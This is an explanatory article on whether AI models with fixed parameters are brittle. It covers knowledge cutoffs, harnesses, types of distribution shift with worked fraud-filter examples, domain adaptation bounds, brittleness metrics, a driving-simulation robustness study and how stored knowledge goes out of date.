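# Why AI models with fixed parameters are brittle when the world changes or tasks run long

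## What stays fixed and what can change in a deployed model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. Training is expensive, and developers do it before release and usually leave the parameters unchanged afterward. Every user then gets a model with the same parameters for months, while software libraries, prices, laws and the users' own habits keep changing.

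Some researchers hold that fixed parameters make models brittle, meaning that a small or ordinary change in conditions can greatly reduce their performance, often without warning. They worry most about long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, so an early mistake affects later ones. Yet models with fixed parameters have become much better at unfamiliar problems and at tasks that last for days. So it isn't obvious that the fixed parameters cause the remaining failures, and finding out requires being precise about what is fixed.

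### Training, inference and the cutoff

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 (TechBriefly, 2025) and presented it mainly as a model for writing code. Programmers could use it through Claude Code, the company's coding assistant.

A model like this is a mathematical function. Its input, called the context, is everything the model receives for the current output, including the user's request, standing instructions, files and the results of its own earlier steps. Software splits the context into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model computes p_θ(next token | x), the probability of each possible next token given the context x and the parameters θ. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

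During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts θ a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Anthropic (2026) describes two stages for its recent models. In pretraining, the model acquires language from large and varied datasets, and post-training then turns it into a useful assistant. Both stages change θ. During inference, when the finished model runs to produce output, θ stays fixed and only x changes. If a programmer tells the assistant that it called the wrong function, the correction goes into x. The correction is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved it.

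A model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for Sonnet 4.5. The training data run to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025, about eight months before its release. The gap between the two dates probably exists because people keep writing about a month's events long after it ends. The dates for OpenAI's GPT-5, a competing model released around the same time, look similar.

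| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (all training data) | 30 September 2024 |
| Release | 29 September 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Notice of retirement | 30 September 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| End of service | 30 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 (planned) |
| Recommended replacement | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |

The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list. The parameters behind a service normally change rarely and all at once. On Sonnet 4.5's last day of service, its reliable knowledge cutoff was 22 months in the past. An application that switched to Sonnet 5.5 that day moved to a model with a cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

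A model can also fall behind newer models without getting worse. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, an entry in the research group's model rankings, lists GPT-5 as first of 136 models at its release and tied for 71st of 242 since then. Its rank fell because better models had arrived, which is not evidence of brittleness.

### Parameters, context, harness and product

People who call a deployed model "static" or "frozen" may be referring to its parameters, its context, the software around it, or the product a customer buys. In current services, normally only the parameters are fixed.

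The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context, tools and memory, and carries out the model's actions. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) counts prompts, tools, rules for managing context, sandboxes and recovery paths among its parts, and treats a coding agent as the model plus the harness. An agent is a model in a harness that takes a series of actions and receives their results. In a coding agent, the model produces a command, the harness runs it on the programmer's machine and adds the output to the context, and the model then produces the next command.

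*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) writes the model as F_θ, where θ is its fixed parameters, and the harness at interaction step n as H_n. The harness combines the new input with selected memory and capabilities to build a context z_n, and the model computes its output from that context. The harness and the context carry the subscript n because they can differ from one step to the next.

Providers promise to keep a model's parameters θ fixed. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to never update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and to release any new version under a new ID.

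Unlike the parameters, the context changes with every message in ordinary use. It stays fixed only in something like a written exam, where a tester gives the model a set prompt and no tools. Two techniques also bring in material from outside the conversation. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and places what it finds in the context. With memory, the harness saves notes from one session and supplies them in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists web search and file search among the model's supported tools, and Anthropic added a memory tool to its programming interface on the day it released Sonnet 4.5. So a model whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2025 can still receive the manual of a software library from 2026, though how well it uses the manual depends on how well it learns from context.

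The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider or an application's developer places in the model's context, can by itself have a large effect on its behavior. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 political topics, with the two requests in each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. Another Claude model graded the answers. With no added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases. On the public website claude.ai, where the system prompt includes instructions to engage even-handedly, the same model did so in 60.2% of cases.

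Harnesses change too, sometimes for the worse. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep messages short, which in a later test lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%. By 20 April, it had undone or repaired all three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the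 weights never changed during this period.

To users, this looked like the model getting worse. At first, neither Anthropic's staff nor its tests reproduced the problems. Attributing a failure in deployment to fixed parameters requires ruling out this kind of cause, which outsiders often can't do.

Finally, a product may keep its name while the model inside it changes. Unless a customer pins a version, the short names "sonnet" and "opus" in Claude Code point to the newest version, and Anthropic warns companies that an update can break their users' setups without any action on their part. Even when a version is pinned, the request routers, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking a token from the probabilities) can change, because they sit outside the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to them occasionally cause small differences in behaviour under the same model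 ID. Tools can also be added separately from model releases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and separately gave its agent service the ability to operate a web browser.

Customers also cannot keep a pinned model forever. Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release, meaning it stops recommending them and sets a retirement date. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, while OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models. Requests to a retired model fail.

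### Why developers fix the parameters

The most obvious reason a deployed model's parameters stay fixed is that changing them takes a lot of money and computing resources. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al., 2025) cites estimates that training a model on the scale of GPT-4.5 probably took tens of millions of dollars, and observes that full retraining is often the only remedy in use for an outdated model. Smaller adjustments during use are less expensive but still demanding. Training software has to compute a gradient for each parameter it adjusts and usually keeps two running averages per parameter, so changing a model takes several times the memory of running it. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) considers full adjustment of billion-parameter models impractical during use because of the memory,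 computation and delay involved. Lighter methods alter only a small fraction of the parameters, but the survey describes keeping them efficient through repeated changes in conditions as an unsolved problem.

Fixed parameters also let one copy of a model serve many people. A provider can load the weights once on a group of processors and run thousands of users' requests through them, because only the context differs between users. If each programmer's corrections changed the weights, the provider would need a separate version for each programmer, or one company's coding habits would affect the answers another company gets. Small add-on sets of parameters for each customer would reduce this problem but not remove it. Providers already find a few dozen versions a burden. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude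 Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping them public. OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers train their own variants of its models. It stopped accepting new users in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs, even from active customers, after 6 January 2027.

Reproducibility is another reason to keep parameters fixed. A company that has tested its application with a model wants the model to keep behaving the same way, and OpenAI offers dated snapshots for this purpose. Providing the same assurance for a model that changed during use would take much more engineering. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) lists version control and regression testing (rerunning old tests to check that nothing has broken) as requirements for any learning that changes parameters. It also notes that adaptation through context or memory can leave the model unchanged.

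Safety testing also depends on the weights staying fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A testing body's report applies to the model the public will use because the weights do not change between testing and release. If they did, the report would gradually stop matching the model in use. Harmful material is also easier to remove when it is outside the weights, since someone can delete a retrieved document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Even with fixed weights, test results may not hold in every detail for a given product. Anthropic, for example, runs many of its agent safety tests on the model alone, without the protections that its products add.

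Developers also keep parameters fixed because training a model on new data can damage what it could do before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. It seems unlikely to be the only reason, since the costs of serving and testing would remain even if forgetting were solved. But it does mean that developers are not just passing up a working remedy for the sake of convenience.

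### The argument in five premises

The case against fixed parameters comes mostly from research on continual learning, the study of systems that go on improving from experience after deployment. Bell and colleagues call a model with fixed parameters a "snapshot of the world" at the time of training. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), objects that developers train an agent offline and then freeze it while the world keeps changing. And *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) goes further, holding that the path to artificial general intelligence runs through agents that improve after deployment, and that training stronger static models will not be enough. Written out in steps, the argument is this:

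1. A model's parameters reflect the data on which its developer trained it.
2. The conditions in which people use the model differ from those data, and go on changing.
3. A model with fixed parameters cannot adapt enough to the difference.
4. Over many steps, the resulting errors accumulate.
5. Letting the parameters change during use would remove much of the problem.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. If the assistant's parameters mostly hold general skills, such as reading unfamiliar documentation or tracking down a bug, premise 1 would be true only in a sense that does little harm, because those skills don't go out of date with the training data. Premise 2 may not hold for a team that maintains an old program in an old version of a language, since its work changes little from year to year. Premise 3 would be false wherever a manual or a saved note in the context supplies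 what new parameters would have supplied.

Premise 4 depends on whether anything catches the errors. A coding agent that runs its tests after each edit may find and repair a mistake two steps later, in which case few errors accumulate. Errors could also accumulate for reasons other than fixed parameters, since even an agent with fully current parameters will sometimes make a mistake and build on it. That kind of accumulation is not an argument against keeping parameters fixed.

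The claim that fixed parameters are to blame depends on premise 5, which needs more support than the other premises. Even if premises 1 to 4 all hold, changing the parameters might cause forgetting or new errors that cancel the gain. The system also needs some signal of what was right. *Position* therefore limits its case to what it calls measurable deployment, where a reward signal remains available after release, as when a coding assistant records how many of its suggestions programmers accept. Bell and colleagues want continued training but put most of their hope in combining and recombining several models. The method in *Harness Continual Learning* never changes θ. It proposes a new version of the harness and adopts it only if the new version improves on current work, keeps what worked before and passes a validity check. If this kind of learning goes far enough, a system can keep adapting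 for as long as people use it, without any change to its parameters.

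## Distribution shift and brittleness defined

Premises 2 and 3 of that argument both rest on the idea of distribution shift, a difference between the data a developer trained a model on and the data the model receives in use. Some shifts leave every right answer unchanged, so a model that had learned the right answers would not need to change. Other shifts change the right answer to the same question. No fixed function can be right both before and after such a shift, though this limits models with fixed parameters less than it first appears to.

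### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. The data a model meets have a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each input occurring together with each answer. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the shifts that foundation models face by which of two factors changes. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given that input.

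| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In a fraud filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How often each input occurs | The right answer to each input | Customers buy more from abroad |
| Label | How common each answer is | What the inputs behind each answer look like | Fraud becomes more common but looks the same |
| Concept | The right answer to the same input | Possibly nothing | Thieves take up a pattern of payment that used to be honest |

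Suppose a bank runs a filter with fixed parameters on 1,000 card payments. The filter misjudges 2% of the 900 purchases from local shops and 20% of the 100 purchases from foreign websites. That makes 18 + 20 = 38 errors, or 3.8%. A year later, the bank's customers shop abroad more, and 1,000 payments contain 500 of each type. The filter now makes 10 + 100 = 110 errors, or 11%. The error rate has nearly tripled, although the right answer and the filter's verdict for any given payment are the same as before. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. The filter was always poor at judging foreign purchases, but they were only a tenth of the payments at first, so the overall error rate was low.

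Concept shift occurs when the right answer changes for the same kind of input. Suppose the mix stays at 900 type A payments and 100 type B, but the right answer flips for a random tenth of type A. The filter used to get 98% of those 90 payments right, so it now gets an average of 88.2 of them wrong. It still gets 2% of the other 810 wrong, which adds 16.2 errors, and type B adds its usual 20. The total is 124.4 errors, or 12.4% of all payments.

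A bank that tracks only its overall error rate would have trouble telling 11% from 12.4%, though the two problems need different remedies. In the first story, a filter with better training on foreign purchases would have done well in both years without any update. In the second, no filter that uses only the payment's details could have been right in both years.

Label shift usually changes P(y | x), but by an amount the bank can calculate from the new fraud rate, without studying any new frauds. Suppose 30% of frauds happen at night from a new device, against 1% of honest payments. If 1% of all payments are fraudulent, such a payment has a 23% chance of being fraud under Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence). If fraud grows to 5% of payments, the chance rises to 61%. The best verdict on the same payment changes from honest to fraudulent, even though frauds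 look the same as before.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether the part that should stay stable does. This is hard to check for language models because the input is a whole conversation, many different answers may be acceptable, and a benchmark's scoring rule partly determines what counts as right. Zhao therefore treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution. If a tester replaces exact matching with a human judge, or one automated judge with another, a model's score can fall even though its outputs stay the same.

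### What a fixed function cannot do

Yang and colleagues give a simple example of concept shift. When asked which team Lionel Messi plays for, a model trained before 2023 may put a higher probability on Paris Saint-Germain than on Inter Miami, which he joined that year.

Suppose a question x has the right answer y₁ at one time and a different right answer y₂ at a later time. A fixed function f gives the same answer f(x) at both times, so it is wrong at at least one of them. Language models usually pick their answers at random, but the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ given x still can't add up to more than 1, so the probabilities of error at the two times add up to at least 1.

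The same reasoning applies to a stream of inputs. If the right answer changes for a share q of them, and each input occurs as often as before, then any fixed function's error rates before and after the change add up to at least q. In the concept shift above, the right answer changed for 90 payments in 1,000, so q is 9%. However well the bank trains it, a fixed filter that looks only at the payment will have error rates for the two years that add up to at least 9%. The example filter's error rates are 3.8% and 12.4%, which add up to about 16%.

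The proof holds only if the input is identical at the two times. If the input also includes something that differs between them, such as the date t, then one set of parameters can produce both f(x, t₁) = y₁ and f(x, t₂) = y₂. For example, a program that prints today's date has fixed code, but its output stays correct because it reads the clock. A model with fixed parameters is also a fixed function, but its input includes everything the harness puts in the context, which can differ between the two times.

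Telling a model the date often isn't enough. The date helps if the parameters already hold what was true at each date, as they might for a model trained on several seasons of football reports. A model whose training data end in 2022 can work out, when told that it is 2024, that its answer may be out of date, but not that the club is Inter Miami. A news report in the context would supply that fact, and how reliably models use such reports is a question about learning from context.

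The date helps even less in the fraud example, because it doesn't indicate which tenth of the type A payments has changed. Retraining doesn't help much either. If nothing in the payment record distinguishes the affected tenth, a filter can do no better than to keep classifying type A payments as before and get those 90 wrong, whether its parameters are old or new. The bank needs a new kind of data, perhaps a list of shops where thieves have tampered with the card readers. It can then train new parameters on the list or give the list to the old filter as an input, provided the filter has learned to use such lists.

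Premise 3, that fixed parameters can't adapt enough, therefore follows from this proof only when the context supplies nothing new.

### The domain adaptation bound

The fixed-function argument puts a floor under the errors. A well-known theorem puts a ceiling over them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had in mind cases like a spam filter that developers train on one group's email and then give to a new user. Call the training conditions the source S and the conditions of use the target T. For every classifier h in a class H of candidate classifiers,

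ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error of h on the target. On the right, ε_S(h) is its error on the source, which ordinary training is designed to reduce. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The term λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H achieves.

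To prove the bound, let h* be the best compromise. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target.

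We can compute the bound for the fraud filter if we assume that H contains a filter that was perfect under the old rules and two filters that disagree on exactly the type A payments. When the mix moves from 900 type A payments and 100 others to 500 of each, the share of type A falls by 40 percentage points, so half the divergence is 40%. The right answers haven't changed, so λ is zero. The bound is 3.8% + 40% = 43.8%, and the true error is 11%. In the concept shift, the inputs are the same in both years, so the divergence is zero, but λ is 9%, the same quantity as the fixed-function limit. The bound is 12.8%, and the true error is 12.4%.

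So the theorem's bound can be nearly exact or off by a factor of four. Because it is an upper limit, a small value can be reassuring, but a large one doesn't show that a model will fail.

Applying it to a commercial foundation model is harder still. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence. This requires samples of both, and people outside the company have no sample of undisclosed training data. Zhao similarly argues that an opaque training mixture makes it unclear which conditions the training covered, so a model may look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

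Even the developer would struggle to get a useful bound from the theorem. With samples of size m from each distribution, the bound gains a term for sampling error, 4√((2D log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where D is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how flexible the class is) and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. If D is a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, m has to reach about a trillion before this term drops below 1, and an error bound above 1 carries no information. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no classification, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes, whereas a language model writes text.

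Calculating λ requires correct labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases they care about, because users mostly agree on what spam is. Where it isn't small, making the two sets of inputs more alike won't make the classifier work well on the target, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also points out.

Zhao adds an impossibility result. Suppose some inputs occur in use but never in training, and nothing constrains their right answers. Then there are two possible worlds with the same training data but opposite right answers for the new inputs. A learner that has only the training data must respond identically in both worlds, so it is wrong about those inputs in one of them. Further parameter updates cannot fix this without new information that distinguishes the two worlds.

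### Training in stages and the parameter coverage ceiling

Foundation models have several training distributions, not the single one assumed so far. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define shift separately for each stage of training. These stages typically include pretraining, training on example instructions and responses, and post-training on human preferences. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability is below some threshold.

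This can change the diagnosis of a failure. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for the pretraining data but unusual for the instruction-training data. If the model fails on it, the likely fault is in following the instruction, and newer facts wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues also grade each stage's data by what is available: a representative sample, only summary statistics or a skewed sample, or nothing. Pretraining data for proprietary models often fall into the two worse grades. Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with training data then lack a representative sample to use.

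The paper's main theoretical idea is the "parameter coverage ceiling", a limit on the inputs a model can handle through practical adjustments to its parameters θ. These adjustments can be a few small steps during use or full fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected data. An input is within reach if at least one of the resulting parameter settings brings the expected loss on it below a chosen tolerance. Wang and colleagues argue that two kinds of input always stay out of reach. One kind needs information that is neither in the parameters nor derivable from the data available during use, such as events after training or private documents. The other needs exact calculation, such as multiplying very long numbers. They then add outside resources (documents, tools, a human to ask) and show that the system can handle everything it could before plus whatever the resources make possible.

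The paper calls this last proposition tautological by design, and it is, because the union of two sets is never smaller than either one. The proposition gives no reason to think any actual retrieval system works well, and the paper leaves open whether today's retrieval beats today's fine-tuning.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that some inputs lie beyond the ceiling, which it supports only in outline. For missing facts, the reasoning is that a parameter update can encode only what was in the data used to make it. That seems right, but it applies equally to parameters that change. A model that trains itself every night but has never received a report of Messi's transfer lacks that fact just as a model with fixed parameters would. So the ceiling partly supports premise 3 but undermines premise 5, the claim that letting parameters change would remove much of the problem.

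The ceiling also depends on which data the updates may use. The argument sketch covers methods that adapt to unlabeled inputs, and questions about which club Messi plays for don't contain the answer. But the definition also allows full fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned on a news report could learn his new club. This contradicts the paper's statement that retrieval is the only solution for facts that change with time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous version of the argument would have to define "feasible" precisely. Their practical case is stronger than their formal one, because fine-tuning is slow and expensive and can't cover what happens after it ends.

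The claim about exact calculation is weaker. It is based on 2023 experiments in which networks failed at exact symbolic operations beyond a modest size, and on theoretical limits for networks of fixed depth. But a model that writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back runs the same parameters many times, so a limit on one run need not limit the whole calculation. Even if it did, the same limit would apply after the parameters were updated.

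Wang and colleagues answer seven objections and concede two of them at least in part. They accept that systems with outside resources fail in new ways, through wrong documents, faulty tool output and errors that compound. But they point out that people can inspect a retrieved document, which they can't do with a fact stored in the weights. They also withdraw an earlier claim that such systems can do everything that adjusting the model can, because choices a developer makes during training, such as which data to include, have no equivalent when the model is used.

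Under the paper's definition, an "agentic" system must diagnose the shift, choose among responses that include at least one parameter update, use something outside the model, and check its output and try again if needed. A coding assistant with fixed parameters that looks up documentation and reruns its tests does not qualify, because it has no parameter update to choose. By the paper's own account, much of its supporting evidence comes from systems like this that meet only some of the requirements, so that evidence is partly about how far a system can get with fixed parameters.

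### Brittleness and what resembles it

Plain inability, random error and gradual decline can all look like brittleness to someone who sees only the failure. Each needs its own measurement.

Inability is the easiest to rule out. A model that can't do a task fails at it under normal conditions too, so the measure is its baseline accuracy. For brittleness, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the accuracy under changed conditions by the baseline accuracy and cap the result at 1:

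R = min(accuracy after the change / baseline accuracy, 1)

They calculate this ratio, where 1 means no loss, separately for reworded instructions, altered surroundings (such as a database that returns its columns in a new order) and faults (such as a tool that stops responding).

R can understate the effect of a shift when baseline accuracy is high. Under covariate shift, the fraud filter's accuracy falls from 96.2% to 89%, which gives R = 0.93, but its error rate nearly triples, from 3.8% to 11%. That is a large loss for a bank that pays for every error, so in such cases it makes sense to report the ratio of errors alongside the ratio of accuracies.

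An agent that fails a reworded task might also have failed a second try at the original wording, because its tokens are chosen partly at random. Evaluators therefore need to repeat tasks to account for random error. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share p of successes and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because consistent failure also scores 1, the score means little without the baseline accuracy.

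Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate inability from brittleness in another way. They take questions from standard benchmarks and alter the wording without altering the answer, by adding typos, extra spaces, irrelevant padding or paraphrases. Let Y be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

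The first part is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large if the model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. Two models that each get 50% overall would look the same on an ordinary benchmark but can have very different brittleness scores. A model that answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none has a brittleness score of 0, while one that answers every question correctly in half its wordings has a score of 1.

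In these tests, changes in wording accounted for as much as half of a model's variance, and a single type of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. For each type, the researchers measured the drop from the clean questions to the worst-performing alteration, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The better models were little affected by padding but still vulnerable to typos and similar damage to words, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5% and GPT-5's by 9.3%. Padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

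These results probably overstate the brittleness of the models people now use. Both commercial models have successors, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version of a question only once, so some of what they count as sensitivity to wording may be random error, which is why they call their figure an upper bound. A typo is a covariate shift, in which the right answer stays the same. One fixed function could in principle handle every spelling, so this weakness is more a problem with how developers trained the parameters than with keeping them fixed.

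Detecting gradual decline requires measuring accuracy at several distances from the training conditions. A model that loses two points of accuracy with each step away from those conditions is declining gradually, while one that loses thirty points at the first step is brittle, even if both end at the same accuracy. The natural measures are the average slope for gradual decline and the largest drop between neighboring steps for brittleness. For decline over time, the steps are months since the knowledge cutoff.

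Whether a model's confidence signals its likely errors is another separate property. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. If an agent is 80% confident on a group of tasks, it should succeed on about 80% of them, and the average gap between the two figures measures its calibration. They also compare every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence, where 50% is no better than chance. A fraud filter that got 20% of foreign purchases wrong but flagged them as doubtful would do far less damage than one that gave them the same confidence as local purchases.

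Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models and two benchmarks over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose more. They say consistency and predictability most need work. If they are right, some of what users experience as brittleness is random error, or ordinary error that comes without warning, and neither has an obvious connection to fixed parameters. Such comparisons are sensitive to their design, though. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cautions that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks and the judge, and that an apparent difference between agents may only reflect which tasks suit which agent.

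### A driving test that changes several conditions at once

Few experiments control the size of a shift well enough to plot how performance changes as the shift grows. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) did so for driving in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained small driving models in one environment and tested them in others that differed in one, two or three factors.

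The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from recordings of real drives. The model received camera images and controlled the car, so each action affected the next images it received. An episode lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds. It counted as a success if the car got to the end without an event such as a collision or leaving the road. Each condition had 100 episodes, with the same routes and random seeds for every model in a comparison.

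Some models learned to drive directly from the images, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, two standard designs for processing images. Others processed the images with a large vision model already trained on broad data, such as BLIP-2, CLIP or DINO. The researchers kept its parameters fixed and trained only a small transformer on top of it. The figures below are average success rates for models whose home environment was a rural road on a dry summer day with cars.

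| Driving model | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Transformer, one image at a time | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Transformer, 16 images at a time | 61% | 61% | 46% | 37% |
| Transformer on fixed BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89% | 88% | 90% |

The convolutional network is the clearest example of brittleness. It drives perfectly at home, but its success rate falls by 59 points, to 41%, at the first change. The transformer that reads one image at a time loses 37 points at the first change and about 7 more at each of the next two. The version that reads 16 images succeeds 61% of the time after one change, close to the single-image transformer's 63%, but it also succeeds only 61% of the time at home. Its ratio R after one change is therefore about 1, which reflects its robustness to that change, not how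 well it drives.

With CLIP or DINO in place of BLIP-2, success stayed between 82% and 89% under one to three changes. Every model in the table had fixed parameters during the tests, so fixed parameters can't explain a gap between 49% and 90%. The breadth of the earlier training is a more likely explanation, although the large vision models also do far more computation. BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per decision in a simulator that produces a new image every thirtieth of a second, so the BLIP-2 version could not have driven a real car.

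The drop in performance depended as much on which factor changed as on how many did. Averaged over the models, moving from country to city or from day to night each lowered performance by about 31%, swapping cars for animals by about 10%, and adding rain by about 7%. The effects of combined changes were not additive. City and night together lowered performance by 29%, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%.

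The flat line for BLIP-2 plots averages that hide differences between conditions, as the fraud filter's 3.8% did. Its 89% under one change is an average over five conditions. It succeeded at least 92% of the time in four of them, but only 60.6% of the time in the fifth, the same dry summer day in a city. The average for three changes covers only three conditions, none of them a dry city by day, which largely explains why it is slightly higher than the average for two. Mallak and Maalouf attribute the rebound to interactions between factors. There are some, but the choice of conditions also explains part of it.

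Training data made a large difference. A transformer trained on snowy winter days kept 98% success after one change, against 65% for one trained on the same amount of summer driving, though the advantage had mostly gone by the second change. Adding more of the same data helped less. Going from 5 to 14 recorded drives in the summer environment raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 52% to 57%. When the researchers added summer nights on rural roads to the BLIP-2 version's training, its success in the dry daytime city rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the second training set contained no city driving. Its success in the original training environment fell by less than two percentage points.

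## How a model's knowledge goes out of date

When people call a model out of date, they usually mean that some of the answers stored in its parameters are no longer right, which is concept shift over time. Bell and colleagues call this "time-shift forgetting", an odd name because the model retains the old answers, such as who was champion three seasons ago.

Different kinds of knowledge go out of date in different ways. A new price or prime minister simply replaces the old one. Word use changes as terms like "COVID-19" appear. Software interfaces change when a library's maintainers rename a function or drop an option. Version 0.13 of seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, replaced an option called "bw" with two new ones. Laws are harder to handle because the old version often still governs what people did while it was in force, so a model needs both versions and has to match each to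 the right dates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of outdated answers about statutes, reports that earlier research found opposite biases, with some models doing better on older material and others relying too heavily on recent material. A model's estimate of the current date also falls further behind each day.

An outdated model can give an answer that used to be right, or it can make one up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counted both kinds of error in six small open models, testing each on 3,511 items. Llama 2, whose training data end earliest, in September 2022, made the most errors of both kinds. It also has the oldest design of the six, so the age of its data may not be the only reason.

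### Decline measured against a control

Some months' text is harder to predict than others, so plotting a model's score month by month doesn't by itself show aging. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) controlled for this by comparing two copies of a 287-million-parameter language model. They trained one on news articles or scientific abstracts up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both predicted unseen articles from those two years.

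The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability that the model gives each word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The older copy's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on the smaller news collection, 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on the larger news collection, and the gap grew with each month. The study's design explains part of the 16%, because 35% of the control's training text in the larger news collection came from the test years, compared with 6% in the smaller one.

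Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Making the model larger did not slow this decline. For words that had recently become common, the older copy's perplexity was 110, against 22 for all words. The first time such a word appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was only 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context, and 2,719 if it wasn't. So even a small model from 2021, with fixed parameters, could pick up a new word after seeing it once, as long as that first appearance was still in its context.

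In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They updated models of up to 3 billion parameters month by month and tested each month's version, without further updates, on text from its own month and from later months. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on snapshots from the whole period. The table shows the extra perplexity as a percentage of the comparison model's, calculated from their results for the larger model and the simplest updating method.

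| Type of text | From the month when training ended | From later months |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | 19.1% |
| General web pages | −1.1% | 15.6% |
| Stack Overflow answers about programming | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| News | −0.1% | 10.4% |
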